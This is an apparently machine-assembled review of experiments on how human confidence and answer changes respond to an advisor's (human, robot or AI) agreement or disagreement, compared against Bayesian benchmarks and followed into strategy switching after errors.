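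Sanchez and colleagues suggest that participants expected a machine to be better at this task. That would be a reasonable basis for treating the partners differently, since participants knew only each partner's label and answers. The researchers warn that the direction of the effect may depend on the situation. The study's 14 participants are also too few to show how people in general respond to machines.

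Greater willingness to switch helped here only because the partner was so accurate. If the partner had been right just 60 percent of the time, again with independent errors, it would have rejected about 30 right answers and 14 wrong ones in every 100 trials. At the same switch rates, participants' accuracy would have fallen from 76 to about 74 percent.

Another limitation is that the partner was always right on easy trials, so it disagreed only when the participant was wrong. The experiment therefore did not test whether people would resist a false rejection when the right answer was easy to see. As a result, the right answers in the table came only from hard and intermediate trials, while the wrong ones came from all three levels. This may not matter much for the comparison, since difficulty had no overall effect on switching once the researchers accounted for confidence.

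### A finer scale and a smaller advantage

Pescetelli, Hauperich and Yeung (2021), in *Confidence, advice seeking and changes of mind in decision making*, measured confidence in more detail. Their 24 participants each made 480 judgments about which of two boxes held more dots, and rated their confidence on a scale with 50 steps on each side. The researchers adjusted the difficulty to each participant's performance, so that first answers were right on about 76 percent of easy trials and 66 percent of hard ones. A recorded voice, with a picture of a smiling woman, then gave advice designed to be about 10 percentage points more accurate than the participant at each difficulty level. A tone after each wrong final answer let participants learn how reliable the advisor was.

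In half the blocks, participants received free advice on 80 percent of trials, and they switched after 32 percent of rejections. The researchers divided each participant's trials into four equal groups by confidence. From the least confident group to the most, participants switched after 54, 34, 20 and 11 percent of rejections. They gave up 35 percent of rejected answers that were wrong and 25 percent of those that were right. As in the moving-dots experiment, confidence predicted switching much better than correctness did.

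These rates are also below the accuracy-based benchmark. The advisor was right about 80 percent of the time, so if participants had judged both accuracies correctly, they would have switched half the time when their own accuracy was 80 percent. Instead, they reached that point near the bottom of their confidence range. Even in the least confident group, where first answers were presumably right less often than the overall average of 71 percent, participants kept almost half the answers that the advisor rejected.

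In 100 trials with these average accuracies and independent errors, the advisor would reject about 23 wrong answers and 14 right ones. Participants would correct eight of the wrong answers and give up three or four of the right ones, gaining about 5 points of accuracy. This rough estimate matches the rise from 71 to 76 percent that Pescetelli and colleagues observed. Participants would have reached about 80 percent if they had always followed the advisor.

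Participants also varied widely around the averages. Some never switched after a rejection, and one switched 72 percent of the time, even though the staircases and the programmed advice gave everyone a similar reason to follow the advisor.

#### Three responses to a rejection

Most participants' responses to a rejection fell into three groups. Sometimes they ignored the advice and their confidence didn't change. Sometimes they kept their answer but became slightly less confident. Sometimes they switched, usually with almost no confidence in the new answer. Most people used a mixture of these responses, in proportions that varied widely.

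This pattern does not fit Bayesian updating on the advisor's accuracy if that accuracy is fixed. When an advisor who is right 80 percent of the time rejects an answer, a Bayesian's confidence in it should fall by 33 points if it started at 60 percent, but by only 12 points if it started at 95 percent. Participants' average drop instead grew with their initial confidence. This was partly because participants who switched answers had to cross the middle of the scale, which was further away for those who started out more confident.

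Participants fell into separate clusters that ignored the advice, softened their view or switched, and Pescetelli and colleagues conclude that they were using a mixture of simple strategies. The researchers also considered a more complicated Bayesian explanation, in which participants might have assumed that the advisor found each trial as hard or as easy as they did. A rejection would then carry more weight when the participant was confident. But this explanation predicts one smooth pattern of updating, so it cannot easily account for the separate clusters.

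People can also be right to switch answers on an AI's advice without feeling very confident in the new answer. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, participants made their own decision before seeing advice that contradicted it. Those who correctly changed a wrong answer were no more confident in their final answer than those who ended up with an error, so final confidence was a poor guide to whether switching had been right. Participants were most confident when they kept a right answer against wrong advice.

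#### Paying for advice

In the other half of the blocks, Pescetelli and colleagues' participants could buy advice after giving their first answer. A right final answer earned 5 points, a wrong one lost 5, and advice cost 1. Buying advice therefore broke even, on average, if it raised the chance of being right by 10 percentage points.

Buying advice makes sense only if it might change the answer. Someone who is 60 percent confident could raise their chance of being right to 80 percent by following an advisor that is 80 percent accurate. That gain is worth 2 points, and the advice costs 1. Someone who is 90 percent confident should keep their answer even if this advisor rejects it, so the advice wouldn't help them. The advice is worth its price only to people who are less than 70 percent confident.

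Participants' choices broadly followed this logic. On average they bought advice on 25 percent of trials, ranging from about 80 percent when their confidence was lowest to none when it was highest. As with switching, the decision depended on how sure they felt, and the actual difficulty of the trial did not predict it once the researchers accounted for confidence. Participants whose confidence better distinguished their right answers from wrong ones also bought advice more consistently when unsure, with a correlation of 0.67.

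Participants who bought advice more often also switched answers more often when they received it free. This suggests that people differ in how much they value advice in general, not just in when they feel unsure. The same advisor's advice had more influence when participants had paid for it, even after allowing for their initial confidence. They seem to have been reluctant to waste their money. This response would otherwise be irrational, but it brought them closer to the Bayesian benchmark because they used free advice too little.

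### Rejections by a real AI

The advisors in these experiments were programmed to be more accurate than the participants. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used real AI predictions and a harder task. Its 27 participants, all master's students, had to choose which of eight panels completed a grid of shapes. The advice came from either Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, or DCNet, a neural network trained on these puzzles. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before seeing the AI's answer, and the screen showed the AI's past accuracy, which was about 76 percent.

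On the 206 trials where the AI disagreed with them, participants adopted its answer 82 percent of the time when their confidence was lowest and 36 percent when it was highest. Each extra point of confidence reduced the odds of adopting the AI's answer by about 42 percent, after accounting for whether the participant and the AI were right. This was an exploratory analysis of a small sample, but it suggests that the link between confidence and switching also holds outside simple two-option tasks. Colombatto and Fleming found a compatible pattern without using a real AI. Their participants reversed 30 percent of rejected answers, and did so more often when they had been wrong or the trial was hard.

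More switching would have helped Cohen and colleagues' participants much less than it would have helped those in the dot experiments. The paper's percentages imply that the AI was right on 108 of the 206 disagreements, or 52 percent. Participants were right on 50 percent of these trials after seeing the AI's prediction, so always copying it would have raised their accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. These later answers were right on 65 percent of the disagreements where the AI was right, but on only 34 percent of those where it was wrong. The AI's stated accuracy of 76 percent was a poor guide to these trials because it combined DCNet's results on a standard test set with Claude's on 16 puzzles, and because disagreements are more likely when one party has made a mistake.

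## How confirmation and rejection change confidence

If an advisor's errors are independent of the participant's, accuracy-based updating predicts that confirmation raises the log-odds of the first answer as much as rejection lowers them. In experiments, people do become surer after confirmation and less sure after rejection. Which change is larger varies between experiments, partly because researchers have measured confidence in very different ways.

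### Betting as a pair

Pescetelli, Rees and Bahrami (2016), in *The Perceptual and Social Components of Metacognition*, used bets to measure confidence. Sixteen pairs of men watched two brief displays of striped patches and decided which display contained a patch with higher contrast than the rest. Each man first answered privately and bet between 20 pence and £1 on his answer. The two then saw each other's answers and bets, talked, and placed a joint bet on a joint answer. A staircase procedure adjusted the difficulty so that each man was right about 71 percent of the time.

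The researchers varied what the men could see independently of whether they agreed. The odd patch was in the same display for both men on 156 trials, in different displays on 50, and absent on another 50. The men did not know that the patch could appear in different displays for each of them.

Joint bets were higher than private bets when the men agreed and lower when they disagreed. Joint bets were also higher when an odd patch was present. The gap between joint bets after agreement and after disagreement was the same size whether or not the patch was present. Agreement explained about four times as much of the variation in joint bets as the presence of the patch did.

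If the men had weighed each source of information by its reliability, they should have relied more on their partner's agreement on trials without an odd patch. They did not, but this is a weak test because the partner had seen nothing on those trials either, so his agreement was uninformative.

The researchers compared several rules for turning two private bets into a joint one, and adding the bets, counting opposing bets as negative, fitted best. If bets run from 1 to 5, two men who bet 2 and 3 on the same display would jointly bet 5. If one man bet 4 and his partner bet 1 on the other display, the pair would bet 3 on the first man's display. The pairs earned about as much as they would have by following this rule, and more than they would have by averaging their bets or adopting the higher one. Bayes' rule also adds, but it adds log-odds, and an extra 20 pence may not always represent the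 same amount of log-odds.

Agreement raised joint bets by more than disagreement lowered them. Joint accuracy followed the same pattern, so the difference in bets need not reflect a bias toward good news. If two people are each right 71 percent of the time and make independent errors, agreement raises the chance that a private answer is right by 15 percentage points, to about 86 percent, and disagreement lowers it by 21 points, to 50 percent. The pairs avoided much of the 21-point loss because they could compare bets before choosing between their two answers, and they chose the right one far more often than they would have by chance. Their accuracy therefore fell less after disagreement than it rose after agreement.

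The asymmetry concerns confidence in an answer the pair chose after seeing both opinions. It does not show how much a rejection lowers one person's confidence in their own first answer. Measuring that would require private confidence ratings before and after the advice.

### A robot with random advice

Holbrook and colleagues collected such ratings in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, using a robot whose advice was random. The task was a simulated drone mission over 12 sites. At each site, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for about two thirds of a second each. Four were marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried and rated their confidence from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("extremely").

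The robot then gave its own opinion. It confirmed half of each participant's answers and rejected the other half, regardless of whether they were correct. Participants identified the target again, rated their confidence again, and decided whether to fire a missile. They never learned whether they had been right. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike.

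In Experiment 1, 135 students worked with a life-size humanoid robot that was either in the room or projected on a screen. The robot's physical presence did not affect how often they followed its advice. In Experiment 2, 423 American adults worked online with one of three virtual robots.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the answer after confirmation | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Reversed the answer after rejection | 58.3% | 67.3% |
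| Change in confidence, answer confirmed and kept | +16.0 | +16.1 |
| Change in confidence, answer rejected but kept | −9.5 | −8.4 |
| First confidence, answer rejected but kept | 66.0 | 67.0 |
| First confidence, answer rejected and reversed | 48.9 | 50.0 |
| Final confidence, answer rejected and reversed | 48.4 | 54.0 |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final accuracy when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

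Decisions about the missile followed the same pattern. After the robot rejected their first identification, participants went against it in 62 percent of cases in Experiment 1 and 67 percent in Experiment 2. They were less willing to give up "civilian" answers than "enemy" answers. The robot's manner had only a small effect. People reversed 68 or 69 percent of the answers rejected by a robot that talked with them, and 65 percent of those rejected by a machine that displayed its advice in a text box.

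Following the robot reduced accuracy because most first answers were right. An advisor that rejects answers at random will mostly reject right ones, and reversing a right answer makes it wrong. In Experiment 2, the final answers of participants who disagreed with the robot were less accurate than chance.

#### Why the ratings cannot settle the question

Confidence rose by 16 points after confirmation and fell by 9.5 points when participants kept an answer despite a rejection. These figures do not show that confirmation has the stronger influence, because participants kept only 42 percent of rejected answers, and the 9.5-point fall leaves out most of the cases in which rejection had its greatest effect. Participants were also initially more confident in the answers they kept, at 66 on average, than in the answers they gave up, at 49.

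Even with the reversals included, the result depends on how one counts them. In Experiment 1, people who reversed went from a confidence of 49 in one answer to 48 in the opposite answer. Holbrook and colleagues treat this as almost no change in confidence. On a single line with one answer at each end, like the bar in the dot tasks, it would be a 97-point move. The average shift over all rejections would then be about 61 points, nearly four times the rise after confirmation. But that comparison exaggerates the effect of rejection relative to confirmation, because the end of the scale limits rises much more than falls.

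Converting the ratings to log-odds would not help either, because a rating halfway between "not at all" and "extremely" confident does not mean a 50 percent chance of being right. The experiments also had no trials in which people answered twice without hearing the robot's opinion, so some of the rise in confidence after confirmation may have come from answering a second time.

#### Was it unreasonable to trust the robot?

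Holbrook and colleagues describe the result as overtrust. Participants would have done better to ignore the robot, but they did not necessarily reason badly. The robot told them that it could process images of this kind and that it could make mistakes. Nobody told them that its advice was random. In Experiment 2, participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 on average and their own 2.9. For someone who believes the robot is better at the task, giving up an answer it rejects is usually the right choice.

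Without feedback, participants had almost no way to tell from 12 trials that the robot was faulty, though the paper suggests they might have realised this because it disagreed with them half the time. A participant who is right 72 percent of the time should expect about 63 percent agreement from a robot that is right 80 percent of the time, if their errors are independent. Six agreements out of 12 are only about 1.5 times as likely with a random robot as with one that is right 80 percent of the time.

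Their high opinion of the robot is harder to defend, because it rested on little more than the robot's introduction and their general expectations of such machines. People who rated the robot as more intelligent reversed more of the answers it rejected and gained more confidence when it agreed, which suggests that beliefs about its competence influenced how they used its advice. But they rated it after the task, and may have judged it partly by how often they had followed it.

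A warning might have reduced the effect without removing it. In *Source unreliability decreases but does not cancel the impact of social information*, another person's nonverbal signs of agreement affected people's confidence. Agreement from an unreliable person had a smaller effect but still had one, even though participants could tell competent sources from incompetent ones when asked. A small rise in confidence is reasonable if an unreliable source still does better than chance, but not if the source is known to be random.

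### When confirmation changes nothing

Asking participants for probabilities avoids several of these problems because it puts changes of answer and changes of confidence on one scale with a clear meaning. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces each and asked for the chance that the person pictured was over 21. Participants then received advice from an "AI Assistant", either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimate. A bonus rewarded accurate estimates both before and after the advice. The analysis covers 60,252 pairs of estimates, including those in which the estimate crossed 50 percent.

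The advice came from a real age-recognition model that was right on 76 percent of the photographs. It recommended "over" for 82.5 percent of people over 21 and 30 percent of those under 21. If the model's errors are independent of the participant's, an "over" recommendation should multiply the odds that someone is over 21 by 0.825/0.30, or 2.75, and an "under" recommendation should divide them by 0.70/0.175, or 4. The table compares these predictions with what participants did on average.

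| Belief that the person is over 21 | Recommendation | Average belief afterwards | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over | 32% | 7% |
| About 45% | Over | About 53% | 69% |
| About 70% | Over | About 70% | 87% |
| About 55% | Under | About 47% | 23% |
| 98% | Under | 78% | 91% |

Confirmation had no measurable effect on people who already leaned far enough toward the recommendation. On average, people stopped responding to a recommendation of "over" once their belief was above 62 percent, and to "under" once it was below 31 percent. The top of the scale cannot explain this, because someone at 62 percent still had room to move up and, by the same calculation, should have risen to about 82 percent.

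Rejection changed people's beliefs, but not by the amounts Bayes' rule predicts. People who were nearly certain moved 20 to 29 points toward the AI, several times as far as the rule predicts, while those who were nearly undecided moved only about 8 points instead of more than 20.

This benchmark is approximate. The AI and the participant looked at the same photograph, so a teenager who looks 30 may have fooled both. If their errors overlap, the table overstates the value of the advice. Participants were also overconfident. Their first estimates were on the correct side of 50 percent for only 62 percent of the photographs, yet they reported probabilities of 96 to 100 percent more often than any other range of the same width. Someone who claims to be 98 percent sure but suspects that this is too high has good reason to become much less confident when the AI disagrees.

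The averages also combine very different responses. Participants left their estimate unchanged on 79 percent of trials, and 32 of the 377 never changed it. An average move of 29 points therefore probably comes from many people who did not move and some who moved a long way. The dot experiment with a recorded voice, described earlier, also found separate clusters of responses like these.

#### Taking the advice literally

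Kovach and colleagues tested an explanation in which people take the advice at its word. "More likely Over 21" means that the chance is at least 50 percent. A person who already believes this has nothing to correct. A person who does not moves part of the way to 50 percent. If *p* is their belief that the person is over 21, their new belief after an "over" recommendation is

$$p_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} w\,p + (1-w)\cdot 0.5 & \text{if } p < 0.5 \\ p & \text{if } p \ge 0.5 \end{cases}$$

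where *w* is the weight they give to their first belief. When fitted to the average responses, the model moves people roughly halfway to 50 percent. It has only this one adjustable number, but it predicted new data better than a version of Bayes' rule with three. The Bayesian version fails because it requires nearly certain people to move least, whereas in the experiment they moved most.

The literal reading leaves out useful information. When the AI recommended "over", it was right 73 percent of the time, which is a good reason for someone who was 62 percent sure to become surer. The researchers told half of the participants the AI's overall accuracy and repeated its success rates for each age group on every trial. The pattern barely changed, so not knowing the AI's accuracy does not fully explain it.

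Some participants may also have left their estimates unchanged because it was easier. A message with each recommendation reminded them that they could change their estimate but did not have to. Someone whose opinion the AI has just confirmed may not bother to move the slider from 70 to 87 percent, particularly when each estimate has only a tiny chance of determining the bonus.

### When rejection changes little

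Kappes, Harvey and colleagues (2020), in *Confirmation Bias in the Utilization of Others’ Opinion Strength*, found the opposite asymmetry. Participants came to the laboratory in pairs and judged whether each of 175 houses was on the market for more or less than a stated price. They bet between 1 and 60 cents on each judgment. Later, in a brain scanner, they saw each house again with their own answer and bet, followed by what they believed were their partner's answer and bet. They could then change their bet, but not their answer. A computer generated the partner's responses, which agreed with the participant's answer half the time.

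The analysis covers 31 people. On average, they raised their bets by 7.9 cents after their partner agreed and lowered them by 3.6 cents after their partner disagreed. On some trials the researchers hid the partner's response, and bets stayed almost exactly the same. Betting a second time therefore does not explain the rise after agreement, a possibility that the robot experiments could not rule out. The drop after disagreement was too small to distinguish reliably from the change on trials where the response was hidden.

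Participants also raised their own bets more when a partner who agreed with them had bet more. If the partner disagreed, the size of the partner's bet made no significant difference. The researchers found both asymmetries again in a smaller group of 17.

Inattention does not seem to explain this, since participants remembered the partner's bets equally well after agreement and disagreement. Kappes and colleagues suggest that people dismiss an opposing opinion as wrong, so its strength doesn't matter to them. Zonca and colleagues' participants also responded too weakly to an advisor's confidence. The house-price results suggest that much of this weak response may come from cases where the advisor disagreed.

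Participants' judgments in the experiment were correct only 52 percent of the time. If the partner had been as accurate as the participant and made independent errors, agreement should have raised the chance that an answer was right from 52 to 54 percent, and disagreement should have lowered it to 50 percent. Large reactions to agreement were therefore no better justified than large reactions to disagreement, and the experiment does not show that people gave confirmation the right weight.

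Bets are also an imperfect measure of belief. Participants won or lost exactly the amount they bet, so anyone who cared only about expected earnings would bet the maximum on any answer more likely right than wrong, and the minimum otherwise. Pescetelli, Rees and Bahrami's pairs faced similar incentives and would have earned more by always betting £1. Participants in both experiments still seem to have used their bets to express degrees of confidence, but we do not know how many percentage points of belief a change of 8 cents represents.

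### Evidence that people register but use less

Experiments on the brain may explain why contrary information has too little effect. Most of these experiments show people more visual evidence instead of giving them advice, which lets researchers follow how people process information after making a choice.

In *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, Rollwage and colleagues showed participants a cloud of moving dots, asked them which way the dots were moving and how confident they were, and then showed a second cloud before the final decision. Both clouds always moved in the same direction, so the second supported a correct first answer and contradicted a wrong one.

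High confidence could reduce changes of mind in two ways, which the researchers distinguished using a drift-diffusion model. In this model, noisy evidence accumulates from a starting point until it reaches a boundary for one of the two answers. Confidence might move the starting point closer to the boundary for the person's first answer. This would be reasonable, since confident people have usually seen stronger evidence and should still take it into account. Confidence might instead change how fast new evidence accumulates depending on which answer it favours. That would be a bias, because the new dots are equally informative in both cases.

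The decisions and response times of 23 people showed signs of both, but the effect on the rate of accumulation was stronger. In another 25 people, the researchers recorded the magnetic fields produced by brain activity. They trained a classifier to recognise "left" and "right" choices from activity during the first cloud, then used it to track how activity shifted between the two during the second. After confident choices, activity moved quickly toward the chosen answer when the new dots supported it, but barely moved toward the correct direction when they contradicted it.

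The design limits these results because contrary evidence appeared only after errors, and supporting evidence only after right answers. If people had paid less attention on the trials they got wrong, and this lasted into the second cloud, the brain would also have responded more weakly to contrary evidence. The measurements also could not show whether the brain failed to take in the contrary dots or took them in without using them.

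*Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex* (Park, Arazi and colleagues, 2025) addressed both points. Thirty participants watched 12 small discs flash up one after another at positions scattered around a hidden average, which they estimated at the end. After the sixth disc, they chose whether the average lay to the left or right of a line. The researchers analysed only trials on which the average was very close to the line. Later discs then fell on either side largely by chance, so participants could see contrary evidence even after a correct choice.

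Discs that supported a participant's choice, meaning those on the chosen side, influenced the final estimate more than contrary discs, which were on the other side. This difference appeared only for the seventh and eighth discs, the first two after the choice. The researchers then measured how much information brain activity carried about each disc's position, and how much of that information also showed up in the final estimate. Activity in parietal cortex, a region toward the back of the brain that is important for judging location, carried about as much information about contrary discs as about supporting ones. But less of the information about contrary discs reached the estimate. Participants with a larger gap between the two in how much information reached the estimate also tended to have more biased estimates.

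Park and colleagues conclude that people register contrary evidence but make less use of it. If so, incentives or training might help people use that evidence, which would be impossible if the brain had never taken it in. However, the evidence that the brain encoded both kinds of disc equally well is only modest for trials on which participants made a choice, and the study did not test any way of reducing the bias.

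On other trials, participants made no choice but received a cue that indicated the correct side 75 percent of the time. They gave extra weight to discs that matched the cue, though the effect was weaker than after a choice of their own. People may therefore interpret new evidence in line with a hint as well as with their own answer, so an advisor who speaks first could influence how they interpret later evidence.

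The house-price experiment partly fits this account. Participants remembered the opposing partner's bet but did not use it. In one area at the front of the brain, activity varied with the partner's bet after both agreement and disagreement. In another area, which helps people monitor and adjust their performance, activity varied reliably with the bet only after agreement. These results are compatible with people registering information and then neglecting it, but they come from a different measurement, task and set of brain regions.

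### What could reconcile the results

The clearest difference between the experiments is whether people could change their answer. Kappes and colleagues prevented this to strengthen participants' commitment to their first judgment. They acknowledge that the results might differ if people could reverse that judgment, and they mention an earlier experiment that allowed reversals, rewarded accurate confidence and found no confirmation bias. However, that experiment used additional visual evidence instead of another person's opinion, so the freedom to reverse may not be the only reason for the difference. In the photograph experiment, participants could move anywhere on the scale, and rejection had a much larger effect than confirmation.

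The advice also differed in how much information it gave. A partner's bet shows how strongly the partner agrees, so a person who already has an opinion can still learn something from a confirmation. "More likely Over 21" gives only a direction, and people who already lean that way may learn nothing new from it. This could explain much of the difference between the house-price and photograph experiments. People's attitudes to AI are a less likely explanation, because the robot's agreement raised confidence by 16 points. Participants in the robot experiment had to give a new rating after every opinion, while those judging photographs could easily leave their estimate unchanged.

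The results on high confidence are harder to reconcile. Rollwage and colleagues found that confident people used contrary evidence the least, but in the photograph experiment the most confident people changed their confidence the most after a rejection. Part of the conflict disappears if we separate people's answers from their confidence in them. Someone whose confidence falls from 98 to 78 percent still gives the same answer, so confident people can keep most rejected answers, as they did in the dot experiments, while becoming much less sure of them.

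But this does not explain why people who were nearly certain changed their confidence more than Bayes' rule requires. They may have recognised that their first estimate was too extreme, or an explicit contradiction may have made some of them reconsider the photograph entirely. The brain studies measured a much faster process. In Park and colleagues' experiment, the extra weight on supporting evidence lasted for two discs, about a third of a second in total. Nobody has shown that the same process governs how people weigh a written recommendation over several seconds.

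A decisive experiment would ask for probabilities before and after the advice, let people change their answer, and include trials without advice. Its advisor would have known accuracy and make errors independent of the participant's. The analysis would include every rejection, whether or not the person changed their answer. The photograph experiment comes closest, but it had no trials without advice, and the AI's errors may have overlapped with the participants'. Even so, its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that confirmation and rejection shift confidence by equal and opposite amounts. Overlapping errors would make the AI's advice less informative, but they would not explain why people who were 70 percent sure ignored its agreement while people who were 98 percent sure became 20 points less confident when it disagreed.

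## How confirmation changes what people do after an error

People almost never change an answer that an advisor has confirmed, and they usually become surer of it. That extra confidence also affects what they blame when they learn that something went wrong. In Neuroscience News' *In Gauging and Correcting Errors, Brain Plays Confidence Game*, the neuroscientist Braden Purcell gives the example of a doctor whose patient gets worse. The doctor can try another treatment for the same illness or revise the diagnosis. A doctor who is sure that the treatment suits the diagnosis has more reason to doubt the diagnosis.

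### An error with two possible causes

Purcell and Kiani (2016) recreated this problem in *Hierarchical decision processes that operate over distinct timescales underlie choice and changes in strategy*, using the two-environment task that Mousavi Harris and colleagues later adapted. Participants answered by looking at one of several targets. In both versions, participants could not tell from negative feedback alone whether they had misjudged the moving dots or chosen the wrong environment.

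How much they should blame the environment depends on how sure they are of the direction. Let *e* be the chance, before any feedback, that the environment is wrong, and let *c* be the chance that the motion answer is right. If the environment is wrong, the feedback is always negative. If it is right, the feedback is negative only when the motion answer is wrong. The total chance of negative feedback is therefore *e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *c*), which simplifies to 1 − (1 − *e*)*c*. After an error, the chance that the environment was wrong is

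$$P(\text{environment wrong} \mid \text{error}) = \frac{e}{1-(1-e)c}$$

Advice changes the value of *c* in this rule. In the earlier example, a participant and an advisor were each right 75 percent of the time and made independent errors. Confirmation raised the chance that the participant was right from 0.75 to 0.90, and rejection lowered it to 0.50. The table shows the rule's results for these values, with *e* set to 0.2.

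| Advice on the motion | *c* | Errors in 100 trials | Of these, environment wrong | Chance that the environment was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed the answer | 0.90 | 28 | 20 | 0.71 |
| None | 0.75 | 40 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Rejected the answer | 0.50 | 60 | 20 | 0.33 |

The environment is wrong on 20 trials in every row. Confirmation makes the environment a more likely cause of an error only because misreading the dots could then explain fewer errors.

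With two environments, switching is the better choice when the chance that the current one was wrong exceeds 0.5. In this example, a single error justifies a switch after confirmation but not after rejection. Confirmation gives people a reason to keep their answer, but if the outcome is then bad, it also gives them a reason to change their strategy.

The confidence needed for a switch also depends on how often the environment changes. Setting the rule equal to 0.5 gives a break-even confidence of (1 − 2*e*)/(1 − *e*). If the environment changes on one trial in ten, a single error justifies a switch only when the person is more than 89 percent sure of the direction. If it changes on three trials in ten, the threshold falls to 57 percent.

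#### Several errors in a row

An error is certain if the environment is wrong and has probability 1 − *c* if it is right, so each error multiplies the odds that the environment is wrong by 1/(1 − *c*). In the example, that factor is 10 after confirmation, 4 without advice and 2 after rejection. Three errors in a row on rejected answers multiply the odds by 8, which is less than the factor of 10 from one error on a confirmed answer. This calculation leaves out the chance that the environment changes during the run. Including it would strengthen the case for switching. A success cancels the effect of earlier errors, because it proves that the environment was right on that trial.

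### Whether people follow the rule

Purcell and Kiani's participants behaved much as if they were following the rule. When they were confident about the motion, they quickly tried the other environment after an error. According to Neuroscience News, they treated errors on less confident answers as partial evidence that the environment had changed, and stayed until that evidence added up to a threshold. They also switched sooner when the environment changed more often.

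The same pattern appears in animals. Sarafyazd and Jazayeri (2019), in *Hierarchical reasoning by neural circuits in the frontal cortex*, trained two monkeys to judge whether the gap between two flashes was shorter or longer than 0.85 seconds. One rule required them to look toward the second flash after a short gap and away from it after a long one. The other rule reversed this, and the rule changed without warning. Before each judgment, the monkeys looked at one of two coloured targets to show which rule they thought applied. They switched their choice of rule more often after errors on easy gaps than after errors on difficult ones, and more often after two errors in a row than after one.

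A model that added up evidence over errors and reset it after each reward could reproduce this behaviour, but only after the researchers gave it an extra tendency to stay with the current rule. A model that switched with a fixed probability after any error could not. This suggests that the monkeys weighed their errors sensibly but did not quite match an ideal observer.

People may also take a shortcut. In a similar task, the 27 participants in *Beta Oscillations and Pupil-Linked Arousal Regulate the Updating of Cognitive Models* switched more often after an error on an easy trial than on a difficult one. If they had also made an error on the previous trial, the odds of switching were 2.3 times as high, but the difficulty of earlier trials did not affect their decisions. They seem to have remembered their earlier errors but not how sure they had been each time, which the rule requires. In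 *Decision prioritization and causal reasoning in decision hierarchies*, Zylberberg (2021) likewise found that a few simple heuristics could account for people's behaviour in a more complex search task, where feedback after errors was also ambiguous.

None of these experiments shows that confidence itself drives strategy switches. Easy trials make people more confident, but they also provide better evidence, and people could be using the strength of that evidence rather than their confidence. Researchers can separate the two by adding an advisor, because advice can change confidence while the dots stay the same.

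### Adding an advisor

Mousavi Harris and colleagues added advice to this task in October 2024. Their four participants had programmed partners but believed they were human. The dots moved for half a second at one of six coherence levels, from 0 to 51.2 percent. The partner's answer and confidence then appeared for one second. With a single click, participants gave their answers for the direction and the environment, and their confidence on a six-step scale. They were told to rate their confidence in the direction only. Each environment lasted 6 trials on average, so the chance of a change between trials was about one in six, close to the value of *e* in the example.

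Every participant worked with four partners, for 300 trials each. The partners combined high or low accuracy with high or low confidence, as in *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* (Esmaily, Zabbah and colleagues, 2023). The program based each partner on the participant's own record, giving the more accurate partners a tenth of the participant's estimated visual noise and the less accurate ones 30 percent more noise than the participant. On about a tenth of trials, participants had to say whether their answer had matched the partner's. They were right more than 90 percent of the time, so they were paying attention to the advice.

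Without advice, participants switched environments more often after errors on clear motion than on weak motion, as in Purcell and Kiani's experiment. With advice, the analysis covered 890 errors, of which 593 followed a confirmation and 297 a rejection. Participants were much more likely to switch if their answer had matched the advice. The coefficient for confirmation was 1.38 in log-odds, so the odds of a switch were about four times as high as after a rejection. For example, a participant who switched after 30 percent of errors on rejected answers would switch after about 63 percent of errors on confirmed ones. In the same analysis, the estimated effect of confirmation compared with rejection was as large as that of a 26-percentage-point increase in coherence.

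Compared with the trials without advice, participants switched more often after confirmation and less often after rejection. The drop after rejection was largest when the motion was weak. Mousavi Harris and colleagues suggest that participants took the partner's disagreement as a sign that they had misread the dots, and so saw less reason to blame the environment. Participants always completed the trials without advice first, so practice may have affected the comparison with those trials. Practice cannot easily explain the difference between confirmation and rejection, since both occurred in the same blocks.

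People switched answers more often with each consecutive error, and the increase was steeper when the advice had confirmed their answer. Rejection mainly weakened the effect of the first error in a run.

#### How far four people can take the argument

The effect was statistically significant in all four participants. Confirmation multiplied the odds of a switch by about 2 to 11 (coefficients of 0.83, 1.00, 1.14 and 2.41). The largest estimate is very imprecise, and that participant's true coefficient could be as low as 0.7. Vision researchers often treat each participant as a separate replication, and four successes out of four are good evidence that the effect exists. But four participants provide little evidence about the effect's typical size or how many people would not show it.

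Another difficulty is that the experimenters did not control which trials became confirmations, because the advice came before the choice. Even at the same coherence, random variation makes the motion look clearer on some trials than on others. A participant who saw it clearly would tend to choose the correct direction, which was usually the partner's choice too. Some confirmations may therefore be a sign that the participant already had good evidence. The analysis adjusts for reported confidence, which should remove part of this problem, but a six-step rating cannot capture everything a participant saw.

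### When the advisor was wrong too

The blame rule can mislead people even when they apply it perfectly. In the example, 28 of every 100 confirmed answers lead to negative feedback. In 8 of those 28 cases, the environment was right but the participant and the advisor had both misread the dots. These are false confirmations. Someone who switches after every confirmed error abandons a correct environment in these 8 cases, and unless the environment changes then, their next answer will be wrong however well they see the motion.

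Switching is still the better policy in this example, because it is right the other 20 times. The case for switching is weaker if the advisor tends to make the same mistakes as the participant. The programmed advisor described earlier confirms 84 percent of a person's right answers and 61 percent of their wrong ones. If that person is right 71 percent of the time, confirmation raises *c* only to 0.77, and the chance that the environment was wrong after an error is 0.52. An equally accurate advisor with independent errors would raise *c* to 0.86 and that chance to 0.64. A person who wrongly assumes that the advisor's errors are independent will be too ready to abandon a strategy that works.

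This mistake is hard for people to notice because negative feedback in the two-level task does not show whether the advisor was right about the motion. After an error on a confirmed answer, people can tell only from later successes and failures whether the confirmation was false or the environment had changed.

### The partner's confidence and accuracy

Under accuracy-based updating, people should give a partner's agreement more weight when the partner is more accurate. They should also give it more weight when the partner is more confident than usual, provided that the partner's confidence tracks accuracy. It did in this experiment, because the program made each simulated partner more confident when its simulated evidence was stronger. People had no reason to give extra weight to a partner who was confident in general.

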